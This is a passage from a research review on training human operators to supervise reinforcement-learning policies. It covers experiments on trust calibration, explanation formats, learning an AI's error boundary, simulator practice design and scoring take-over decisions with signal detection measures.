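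| Faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |

Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right about 83% of the time. People who got no explanation did worse, so they were rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

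The overall share of recommendations that people followed did not differ significantly between the three groups, but it hides which ones they followed. The averages in the table are enough for an estimate. Correct decisions consist of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so

wrong advice followed = (advice followed − correct decisions + robot's error rate) ÷ 2

When the robot gave its confidence, people followed a wrong recommendation in (0.846 − 0.919 + 0.167) ÷ 2 = 0.047 of all decisions. The robot was wrong in 0.167 of all decisions, so people followed about 28% of its wrong recommendations and about 96% of its right ones. Without explanations, the estimates are 57% of the wrong recommendations and 78% of the right ones. With sensor readings, they are about a third and 91%.

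Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have made up simple rules, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence fell below 75%. People who saw the sensor readings could have learned to be careful when the camera showed nothing but the microphone picked up unfriendly conversation. People whose trust is calibrated should rely on the robot selectively in this way.

People who saw the robot's confidence figure felt they understood its decisions much better, even though the figure did not show how the robot reached them. The researchers call this concerning. The result is hard to interpret because they collected only self-ratings, which could not show whether anyone knew that the camera was at fault.

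The robot was also not a reinforcement-learning policy. It calculated its recommendations from a model of the task that its designers had given it. The model included how often the robot's sensors failed and how much each outcome was worth, so the robot could report a probability that a building was safe. Many learned policies produce no equivalent probability. A driving policy that gives braking a probability of 0.98 will nearly always brake, but this doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that braking is right.

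### Better decisions and worse diagnosis

In a follow-up study, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could find the fault. They recruited 61 students from a military college in the United States. The students were 19 years old on average, and only three had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue, so they were closer to future users than to professional operators.

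Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings with eight versions of the robot, which was wrong about three buildings in every mission. Half of the versions gave a confidence figure. After each mission, the students named the parts of the robot that needed repair.

| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.7 |
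| Recommendations followed | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

By the same calculation, the students followed almost all of the robot's wrong recommendations when it gave no explanation, but only about a third when it stated its confidence. They also reported much less trust in the robots whose mistakes they followed more often. The researchers think this is because relying on those robots had led to bad decisions. From the questionnaires alone, a trainer might have concluded that the students were too suspicious of these robots, when in fact they were relying on them too much.

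The confidence figure improved decisions but made the students worse at finding the fault (p = 0.001). Wang and colleagues suggest that students followed the figure without thinking about where it came from. Without it, they had to work out from experience what was wrong. Operators who always practise with such a display could therefore struggle if it fails or its figures become unreliable. Trainers could hide it in some missions and ask operators what they think the policy gets wrong.

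Even a short practice session can correct a first impression. After the first mission, students trusted the versions of the robot that looked like a dog significantly less than those that looked like machines (3.6 against 4.4). From the second mission on, appearance made no significant difference to trust.

Some versions of the robot also admitted their mistakes and promised to learn from them, but this had no significant effect overall on trust or decisions. The students could not see any improvement, because the robot did not change during a mission and the researchers told them that each mission had a new robot. This also means the study doesn't show how well people would get to know one robot over eight missions.

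### When the robot learns during the mission

The group later replaced the planning robot with one that used model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from outcomes without a model of the task. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises the experiment, in which each participant searched 45 buildings with one of three robots. The first gave only its recommendation, and the second also gave its reasons. The third gave both and reported what it had learned, for example that its estimate for the last building was wrong and that it had updated its model.

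The robot's program produced these messages from a decision tree that represented its current policy. The reasons came from the path through the tree, and the descriptions of what the robot had learned came from changes to the tree after an update.

People who got both kinds of message followed significantly more recommendations and made significantly more correct decisions than the other two groups. The extra compliance seemed to come from recommendations to go in without gear. Following that advice saves time if the robot is right but can be fatal if it is wrong, so compliance alone would not have shown that the messages helped.

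This experiment is closer to supervising a learned policy than the earlier missions were, but the researchers still controlled the errors by scripting the sensor readings, so every participant saw the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations. It tested how people respond to explanations from a learning robot, not whether they can keep track of a policy whose weaknesses change as it learns. For example, an operator might learn to take over in the leftmost lane, and then an update might fix that fault and create another elsewhere.

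Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment to see who would follow the robot's recommendations. The robot made five mistakes, two of them deadly. People who followed its first recommendation had a compliance rate nearly 12 percentage points higher on later ones than people who did not. For the recommendation straight after its first mistake, the equivalent difference was nearly 19 points.

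A questionnaire about trust in other people predicted compliance less well than early behaviour did. Operators who scored one point higher followed about 5 points fewer recommendations, the opposite of what the questionnaire's designers intended. In two earlier experiments, the questionnaire did not predict compliance, although early behaviour was also a weak predictor in one of them. Trainers will probably learn more about which operators tend to go along with the policy by watching their first few decisions than by asking them how trusting they are.

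Those decisions don't show whether an operator is right to follow its recommendations. A person who followed every recommendation in this mission would have been correct in 40 of the 45 buildings but would have entered both deadly ones without protection.

### How people learn where an AI fails

The missions measured how well people decided but not how their mental models developed from one decision to the next. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied that development in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a game set on a production line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes go past, and an AI called Marvin classifies each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computes the correct answer. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong answer loses 16, and pressing the button earns nothing.

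Players cannot judge the objects themselves, because the game randomly sets what counts as a defect. They can only do well by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Accepting gains more than it loses on average if the chance of an error is below 20%, because at 20% the expected gain (0.8 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16).

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. On average, the workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as they played. But the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the results may exaggerate how well people learn.

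In one worker's case, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started overriding Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After more losses, the worker overrode it on those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

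Learning was easier when the error boundary was simple. For example, workers scored higher when Marvin failed only on red squares than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, presumably because there were more possible explanations for each mistake. One AI system can therefore be much harder to supervise than another with the same accuracy.

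The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed:

| Chance of error on the faulty type | Chance of error on other objects | What workers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Choices improved over time |
| 85% | 0% | Choices improved over time |
| 70% | 0% | Choices improved over time, but many workers distrusted correct answers |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly any improvement, with about half choosing correctly |

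The best strategy in every row is to override Marvin on the faulty type and accept its answers on everything else. But in the last version, each scattered error cost workers 16 cents and suggested a pattern that wasn't there. Workers also had less reason to look for the right strategy, because accepting an answer on the other objects earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right about them.

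Marvin classified objects one at a time and was not a reinforcement-learning policy. Its mistakes on one object had no effect on the next. A driving policy's actions can lead to a situation that it handles badly, so the operator may have to recognise the problem several seconds before the crash. The button in the game always gave the correct answer, but an operator who takes the wheel can also make mistakes.

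Even so, the results suggest which faults operators can learn through practice. The highway car's main weakness is easy to describe, since it depends only on being in the leftmost lane. But the car has a 0.2 chance of an error there and a 0.05 chance in the other lanes, so, like Marvin in the last row of the table, it sometimes fails outside its main area of weakness. It also fails much less consistently in the faulty lane than Marvin did on the faulty objects, so operators might need many more examples or an explicit hint about lanes. The evidence on this remains thin, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

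### Building a practice session

An operator practising in ordinary traffic would see very few of the situations that matter. Suppose again that the car spends 2% of its time in the leftmost lane. The table below compares 200 stretches of ordinary traffic with a practice session that puts the car in that lane a quarter of the time.

| | Ordinary traffic | Practice session |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches in the leftmost lane | 4 | 50 |
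| Expected errors there | 0.8 | 10 |
| Expected errors in the other lanes | 9.8 | 7.5 |

In ordinary traffic, an operator has about a 45% chance of finishing without seeing an error in the leftmost lane. An operator who does see one has to pick it out from about ten errors elsewhere. The difference between the lanes is much easier to notice in the practice session.

The session puts the car in the leftmost lane more often than usual, but the policy still succeeds or fails there at its normal rate. If the trainer chose only runs that ended in a crash, operators would conclude that the car always fails in that lane. Operators also need to know that the car is in that lane less often in ordinary traffic than in the session. A final block in ordinary traffic would show them this and let them practise staying alert when little is happening.

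Previous experiments offer little guidance on how many errors to include. The robots that made mistakes were wrong in about 11% to 20% of buildings. Wang and colleagues chose 20% because earlier research had found that level suitable for studies of this kind, not because it trains people best. The right number of errors probably depends on the fault. One clear demonstration might be enough if the policy always fails in a certain situation. If it fails one time in five, ten encounters would still leave an 11% chance of seeing no failure (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

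The scenes should also vary in details unrelated to the policy's errors. The production-line worker had to lose money on both red and blue circles before ruling out colour as the explanation. Similarly, if every error in the leftmost lane happens behind a white lorry, operators could think the lorry is the cause. Trainers can use different vehicles in that lane and put white lorries in the other lanes. If the policy has several faults, it may help to introduce them one at a time, since people found two kinds of error harder to learn than one.

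Early runs can pause for predictions and corrections. Later runs should not pause, because operators need to practise under time pressure. A trainer could add time pressure first and then a second task, such as answering radio calls. If both were added at once, it would be hard to tell whether an operator missed a take-over because they misunderstood the policy or because they weren't looking at the road.

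### Reviewing the mission afterwards

When operators take over, they can't see whether they needed to. In the reconnaissance game, people who put on the gear still found out whether the building was dangerous when they went in, but a driver who takes the wheel behind a lorry never learns whether the car would have braked. An operator who takes over constantly might therefore finish the mission without a crash and believe that every intervention prevented one.

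After the mission, the trainer can use the simulator to estimate what would have happened without the take-over. The trainer returns to that moment, leaves the policy in control and runs the scene 20 times with slightly different traffic. At the costs assumed earlier, the take-over was justified if the car crashes in four of the 20 runs, but not if it crashes in only one. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, so decisions near the break-even point need more runs.

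The trainer should do the same for moments when the operator did nothing. Leaving the car in control in the leftmost lane is a bad decision, but it turns out well 80% of the time, so a review that covered only crashes would miss most of these decisions. It would also treat two operators differently for the same decision if only one of them crashed.

Good or bad luck can affect what operators think of the policy as well. Gurney and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which people worked with one of eight versions of the reconnaissance robot. Among people who had worked with the same version and followed the same share of its advice, those who made 10 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and its integrity about 0.2 points higher. The robot had behaved identically towards them, and the outcomes differed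 only because of their own choices. Operators' ratings of the policy after a mission may therefore partly reflect how well they did themselves.

The trainer needs to find out why each mistake happened. An operator who expected the car to brake in the leftmost lane needs to see more of that lane, while one who knew it would accelerate but was answering the radio needs practice at dividing attention. The trainer can't tell these cases apart from the recording, so has to ask what the operator expected the car to do, and should ask before showing the replay. The same question is useful after a good take-over, because the operator may have stepped in at the right moment for the wrong reason.

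## Testing what the operator has learned

A review after a mission can show why an operator missed one take-over. To find out whether the training worked, the trainer needs to give every operator a test with known answers under the same conditions. No single test is enough, because an operator can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

| What the operator does | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
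|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next action or path | Knows what the policy does in that state | Where a long series of actions leads |
| Picks the true continuation of a clip | Recognises how the policy behaves over time | Whether the operator could have predicted it without seeing the options |
| Names the policy's goal | Knows what the policy is pursuing | Faults unrelated to the goal |
| Chooses the better of two policies | Can help decide which one to deploy | Where the better one fails |
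| Finds a fault | Can work out what triggers a failure | Whether the operator would notice it in time |
| Decides when to take over | Can supervise | Why the operator stepped in |
| Describes the policy in free text | Can say how the policy works | Whether the operator can act on this knowledge |

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several of these tests. Next-action questions are easy to mark, because the researcher only has to run the policy to find the correct answer. But people may be able to guess the answers, and a single action explains little about behaviour that takes hundreds of steps. If the highway car keeps its lane in 80% of states, someone who always answers "keeps its lane" will score 80%. Lage and colleagues avoided this by choosing test states in which the policy took each action equally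 often.

To test whether operators can tell which of two policies is better, researchers need an independent measure of the policies' quality. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants chose between pairs of Pac-Man agents, and the researchers checked their choices against each agent's average score and number of steps over 50 games. To test whether operators can find a fault, researchers can create the fault themselves, as Amitai and colleagues did.

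Gyevnar and Towers also suggest a test in which the operator changes the scene until the policy would act differently, for instance by moving the lorry to another lane. The test suits a simulator well, because the simulator can check the answer at once.

### Why the test needs new situations

An operator who has already seen a test scene can answer from memory. Changing the vehicles, as in the practice sessions, helps to show whether the operator understands the policy or only remembers the scene. An operator who has learned the rule about the leftmost lane can apply it to a vehicle they have never seen there, while one who has only memorised a clip may be unable to.

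*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes a test in which participants watched ten runs of an agent that started in the top-left room of a small grid world. They then had to pick the behaviour that matched the policy when the agent started in the top-right room. Participants who had seen randomly chosen examples were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen critical states were right 15% of the time. Each group had only ten people, but 4% is worse than guessing would give on any ordinary multiple-choice question. Watching the agent start in one room probably gave these participants a wrong expectation of what it would do from another.

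Other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from the new starting point. They were right 63% of the time after random examples and 64% after critical states. These scores are higher than the 4% and 15%, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Scoring a mental model

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of an experiment that Anderson and colleagues first published in 2019. The experiment used both predictions and free-text descriptions to measure what people had learned, and the two measures gave different results.

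The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. In a simple strategy game, the agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were harmed. The agent had trained on 30,000 games.

Each person belonged to one of four groups. The control group saw only the game and the agent's moves. The second group also saw saliency maps. A program made these maps by changing one feature of an object, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. The third group saw reward bars instead of the maps, and the fourth group saw both.

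The reward bars split each action's Q-value into six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c is the type of reward. Suppose the agent expects 120 points from enemy damage and −30 from harm to friends if it attacks a big fort, and 70 and 0 if it attacks a small one. The totals are 90 and 70, so it attacks the big fort. The bars show that it does so despite the expected harm to its friends, which the totals alone would not show.

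Participants worked through 14 decisions. Each time, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and explained why, and only then saw its move and any explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric, whose main entries were:

| Point made in the description | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | +25 |
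| It tries to maximise its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers large targets | +12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets | +12.5 |
| It often leaves enemy tanks alone | +10 |
| It expects penalties that it should not expect | +10 |
| It tries to preserve itself (wrong) | −15 |

A hypothetical answer might read, "It always attacks the enemy worth the most points, usually a big fort, while trying to stay alive." It would earn 25 points each for consistency, maximising the score and attacking enemies, plus 12.5 for large targets, but lose 15 for the mistake about self-preservation, for a total of 72.5. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90% of the codes, so one of them coded the rest. Changing the weights of the smaller bonuses and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared.

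Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The gap, estimated from the published variances, was about 23 points, while scores within a group typically varied by about 31. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012), and the difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But each of these comparisons includes the group that saw both, so neither shows that one type of explanation is enough alone.

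The combined group also got more detailed saliency maps than the group that saw only maps. The screen had 24 reward bars, each with its own five maps, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra maps.

The rubric has a more basic problem when used for operators. Its four main concepts describe how the designers wanted the agent to behave, so a person could score 100 without noticing any flaw. The agent did have a flaw, which came from sometimes attacking friends at random during training. It still predicted heavy losses from attacking them afterwards, even though it now did so only when it had no choice. Only eight people noticed this, all of them among the participants who had seen reward bars, and they made up just 13% of those participants.

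A similar rubric for highway driving would give full marks to someone who wrote that the car makes progress, avoids other traffic and steers smoothly. A rubric for supervisors should give most points for knowing where the policy fails.

### Good descriptions and poor predictions

The people who wrote the best descriptions did not always make the best predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some people in the first group tried to weigh everything they had seen, while one person in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Reward bars also increased the mental effort people reported (p = 0.007).

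Reward bars helped people predict how the agent would treat enemy tanks, which it ignored whenever there was another enemy. Most people expected it to defend a friend from a tank. At all three decisions involving tanks, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them. But at two decisions where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

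Anderson and colleagues note that these differences would have cancelled out in an overall average. A trainer should therefore report scores separately for each kind of situation. An operator who predicts every ordinary scene correctly and every leftmost-lane scene wrongly needs different training from one whose mistakes are scattered.

There was no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, even though everyone saw the right answer each time. The decisions varied in difficulty, which could have hidden some learning. Still, a trainer should not assume that operators have learned just because they have practised predicting.

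Prediction and description tasks can also support each other. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted what a StarCraft II agent would do and then explained the agent in writing. The prediction task was mainly meant to get them to reason about the agent's behaviour. A trainer could mark both tasks, since an operator who predicts correctly for the wrong reason is likely to predict incorrectly in the next scene.

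### Why ratings are not a test

Researchers often ask people how well they understand a policy or how much they trust it. These questions are easy to ask, but the answers can be mistaken for evidence of learning. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficiency, and concludes from them that participants found its explanations highly effective. *ReShap* (2026) includes a test in which people infer the agent's action, but its "trust calibration task" consists only of rating trust in two agents from 1 to 5. Judging whether that trust is calibrated also requires a record of how often each agent is right.

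In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether people learn most from the explanations they find easiest to use. They explained the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway in four formats that contained the same rules: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, and a short program. Each of the 231 online participants saw one format.

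The researchers also varied participants' first impression of the car by showing them a one-minute video in which it either reached a finish line or crashed, though it followed the same policy in both. Participants then watched four eight-second clips. For each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options and said how confident they were. Afterwards they answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them.

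People who had the tree predicted more accurately than those who had either kind of text. In the study's statistical model, the advantage was slightly more than one extra correct answer out of four. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001), so a trainer who chose the highest-rated format would have chosen one that led to worse predictions.

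The best format also depended on the person. People with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text than more experienced people did. Some participants without programming experience found the program confusing, and one said it made them doubt their first answer.

Seeing a clip of the crash gave people a less favourable attitude to the explained car (p < 0.05), but it did not significantly change their prediction scores or how useful and easy to use they found the explanation. The format had no significant effect on trust. Whether the crash reduced trust is unclear because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

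The experiment has limits as a model for operator training. The car's policy was a small decision tree, so the explanation could show all of it, which is impossible for a large neural network. Participants also had the explanation beside them and had already seen the questions. The study therefore shows which format people could apply most accurately, but not what they would remember without it.

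### Confidence without accuracy

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of mismatch in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained four agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

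| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 29% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 23% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they were right only slightly more often than chance. They were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, and only about 28% of those confident answers were correct. With the video, people who were very confident were right 60% of the time, so their confidence was some indication of accuracy.

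Even accuracy scores can mislead. People who saw the chart of expected rewards did better than chance mostly because they could identify the agent that was trying to lose a life by its minus sign, since no other agent had negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. Trainers should check whether operators can answer a question using a shortcut that won't exist on the road.

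Explanations can also raise confidence while teaching people very little. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which concerns language models rather than reinforcement-learning policies, 28 people predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61% to 63%. Conversely, the closed-loop teaching that Lee, Simmons and Admoni tested improved predictions without a significant change in self-rated understanding.

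Ratings still have a use. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting them alongside objective measures, because they help to show whether people would adopt an explanation and whether their beliefs match their performance. But it matters how the researchers combine them. Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated a score for each person from both rounds of questions:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

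Here c is confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone gets three of the four questions right in both rounds, but their confidence on every question rises from 0.4 to 1. Their total rises by 1.2, from 0.8 to 2, although they answer no more questions correctly.

A squared-error score avoids this problem by penalizing overconfidence. The operator gives a probability that their answer is right, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An operator who is right 60% of the time but always claims to be certain has an average penalty of 0.40. An operator who is right equally often but claims 60% has an average penalty of 0.24.

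### Scoring take-over decisions

A take-over test most closely resembles the operator's job, but a single percentage score may not show which kind of error the operator made. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which a person picks out signs of trouble from normal behaviour. The operator can leave the policy in control when it is about to fail (a miss) or take over when it would not have failed (a false alarm).

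In an invented test with 100 driving situations, the policy will make an error in 20 unless the operator takes over. A cautious operator catches 18 of the 20 but takes over needlessly 24 times, while a trusting operator catches 10 and takes over needlessly twice. As before, each take-over carries a penalty of 1, whether needed or not, and the operator makes no mistakes once in control.

| | Cautious operator | Trusting operator | Never takes over | Always takes over |
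|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (of 20) | 90% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate (of 80) | 30% | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 88% | 80% | 20% |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 10 | 62 | 112 | 200 | 100 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 2 | 46 | 32 | 40 | 100 |

When the penalty for a missed error is 10, the cautious operator's total is 2 × 10 for misses plus 42 for take-overs, or 62. The trusting operator's total is 10 × 10 plus 12, or 112, which is worse than taking over every time. When the penalty is 2, the trusting operator does better, and the cautious operator does worse than someone who never takes over. The two operators break even at a penalty of 3.75. The trusting operator has the higher percentage of correct decisions whatever the penalty, because that measure counts missed errors and needless take-overs equally.

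The trusting operator mainly overtrusts the car, and the cautious one mainly undertrusts it. Increasing trust might help the cautious operator if errors do little harm, but it would make the trusting operator more dangerous if they do serious harm. A higher trust rating therefore can't count as a better result. An operator who is wrong about which lane to distrust the car in could both overtrust and undertrust it, catching only 10 failures and taking over needlessly 24 times.

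Signal detection theory can separate how well people tell failures from normal behaviour from how readily they step in. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses this distinction to show that people with similar results may be following different decision strategies. The usual measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

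where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The cautious operator has a sensitivity of 1.81 and the trusting one 1.96, so they recognise failures about equally well. Their criteria are −0.38 and 0.98, which means that the trusting operator needs much stronger evidence before stepping in. More clips of the policy might not change that. The operator may first need to learn what a missed error costs. The operator who makes both errors has a sensitivity of only 0.52 and does need a better picture of the policy.

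The best criterion depends on the losses and gains from each outcome (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023). In this example, the break-even chance of an error is 10%, as before, if the loss from a missed error is 10, but rises to 50% if that loss is 2.

An operator's total penalty also depends on how often failures occur. Suppose that only 20 situations in 1,000 need a take-over, the penalty for a missed error is 10, and both operators keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. The cautious operator now takes over needlessly 294 times and has a total penalty of 332. The trusting operator's total is about 135, and never taking over would give a total of 200. A trainer can fill a test with failures to measure the two rates precisely, but has to calculate the total penalty from the failure frequency expected on the job.

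### A minimum test plan

Operators should take a test before training begins. People who have never seen the highway car will expect it to brake behind slower traffic, as a sensible driver would. If it always brakes in three of the four lanes and never in the leftmost one, they will be right in 75% of scenes divided evenly among the lanes, without any training. In Anderson and colleagues' control group, people with more gaming experience tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), and a trainer could mistake this kind of existing advantage for an effect of the course.

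Operators can still score higher on the second test of a before-and-after comparison because they have practiced the test, even if they have learned nothing about the policy. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation. In operator training, this group could watch ordinary driving for as long as the other group uses the simulation.

The trainer needs three sets of scenes of similar difficulty, to use before training, straight after it and later. None of the scenes should appear in the lessons, and different operators should get the sets in a different order in case one set is easier. In each set, operators should predict what the policy will do, decide under time pressure whether to take over, and write a short description of where the policy fails.

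Every set of test scenes also needs some where the policy is known to fail and some that look dangerous but that the policy handles well. Engineers can rerun each scene to decide which take-overs count as necessary. With only 20 failures per set, an operator who catches them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The trainer should set the pass mark before seeing any scores and report results for each known fault separately.

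Before seeing each outcome, operators should say how likely they think their prediction is to be correct. About nine in ten of the predictions they make with 90% confidence should be correct. Wrong predictions made with high confidence deserve attention first, because an operator who feels sure that the car will brake has no reason to watch it closely.

The last set is for a delayed retest. Narayan waited 24 to 36 hours, but the delay should match the usual time between training and supervising the policy, or between refresher courses. An operator who passes right after training but fails a month later may only need a refresher, while one who fails both times probably needs to be taught differently.

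## How simulator training can produce overtrust, and what reduces it

Simulator training may leave an operator certain that the car will brake. Hours of seeing a policy drive well, or a clear explanation of it, can lead people to expect it to handle situations that it can't. Few experiments directly measure over-reliance on a reinforcement-learning policy, and much of the evidence comes from other machines, such as cruise control, diagnostic aids and scripted robots.

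### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the highway car fails in 2% of its runs. An operator who watches 30 runs has about a 55% chance of seeing no failure (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Sixty clean runs are more reassuring, but they let the operator be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%. A car with a true failure rate of 4.9% would still produce 60 clean runs about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

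Whether that is good enough depends on what an error costs. As before, a take-over costs 1 and the operator is flawless.

| Cost of an error | Break-even chance of an error | Clean runs needed to put the rate below it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 50 | 2% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The clean runs also have to come from the situation in question. If the car spends 2% of its time in the leftmost lane, it has to drive about 1,450 stretches of road in ordinary traffic to complete 29 in that lane.

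Luck can also give trainees in the same class different impressions of how often the policy fails. If 20 operators each watch 30 runs, about 11 of them will see no failure. The other nine will see failures in 4.4% of their runs on average, more than double the true rate. Even with fairly chosen runs, the course would leave some operators too trusting and others too wary. An instructor could avoid this by pooling the records, since the class watches 600 runs in total and sees about 12 failures.

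Slides from the US National Academies give the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, which the typical user never encounters. The same reasoning applies to any machine, including one with a learned policy. Most of the evidence on how people respond to a machine they have never seen fail comes from automation without learned policies.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before accepting it. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. For one group, the aid made no mistakes until the end of a two-hour session, and the group's trust in it rose over the first three half-hour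 blocks despite the warning. None of the experiments on learned policies described so far varied how many error-free runs people saw, so we can only infer that trust in a learned policy would rise in the same way.

### Clips and descriptions that flatter the policy

A trainer can unintentionally make a policy's record look clean by choosing the wrong clips. Two experiments on learned policies give some direct evidence of this. In Huang and colleagues' study, people who viewed critical states were less willing to take over even from the worse car. In the study by Menkes and colleagues, low-scoring clips led to worse take-over choices. But participants in both experiments answered questions about isolated scenes, so the results don't show how often operators would leave a faulty policy in control during a whole drive.

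A larger experiment on medical software also suggests that the choice of examples matters. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI that classifies skin lesions. Each person received one of five introductions to the AI and one of five sets of cases. How well people's trust matched the AI's performance varied much more with the set of cases than with the introduction.

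Part of this difference could come from the scoring. The researchers compared each person's trust with the AI's accuracy on the cases that person saw, so someone who reports the same trust whatever happens will look well calibrated on one set of cases and badly calibrated on another. If so, the problem for a trainer is that people didn't adjust their trust to the cases they saw.

Written introductions can also make a machine seem more capable than it is. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on driver assistance, covers research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. In one experiment, 51 people each received a realistic description that listed every potential failure, an idealised description that left failures out, or a wrong description. The thesis reports that idealised descriptions raised trust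 and acceptance at first, but both then declined steadily as drivers ran into limits they had not expected.

Drivers' mental models became more realistic with experience, even if they started out wrong or incomplete. However, the more effort drivers needed to revise these models, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The thesis concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information.

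This result is fairly hopeful for faults that drivers meet often, since experience corrects an introduction that made the system sound too good. But experience won't provide that correction for a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, so the operator may keep trusting the introduction until the fault occurs when it matters.

### Feeling that one understands

Familiarity and explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Towers and colleagues found this mismatch for learned policies in their Ms. Pac-Man study. The pictures that Singh and colleagues tested improved people's diagnoses but also raised their trust in agents that always failed.

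*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports a related trade-off when people judge changes to a policy, between how satisfied they were with an explanation and how good their decisions were. The paper recommends explanations that compare the old and new policies and make the change easy to see. This matters for refresher courses, because an operator who knows the old policy well may assume the new one drives the same way.

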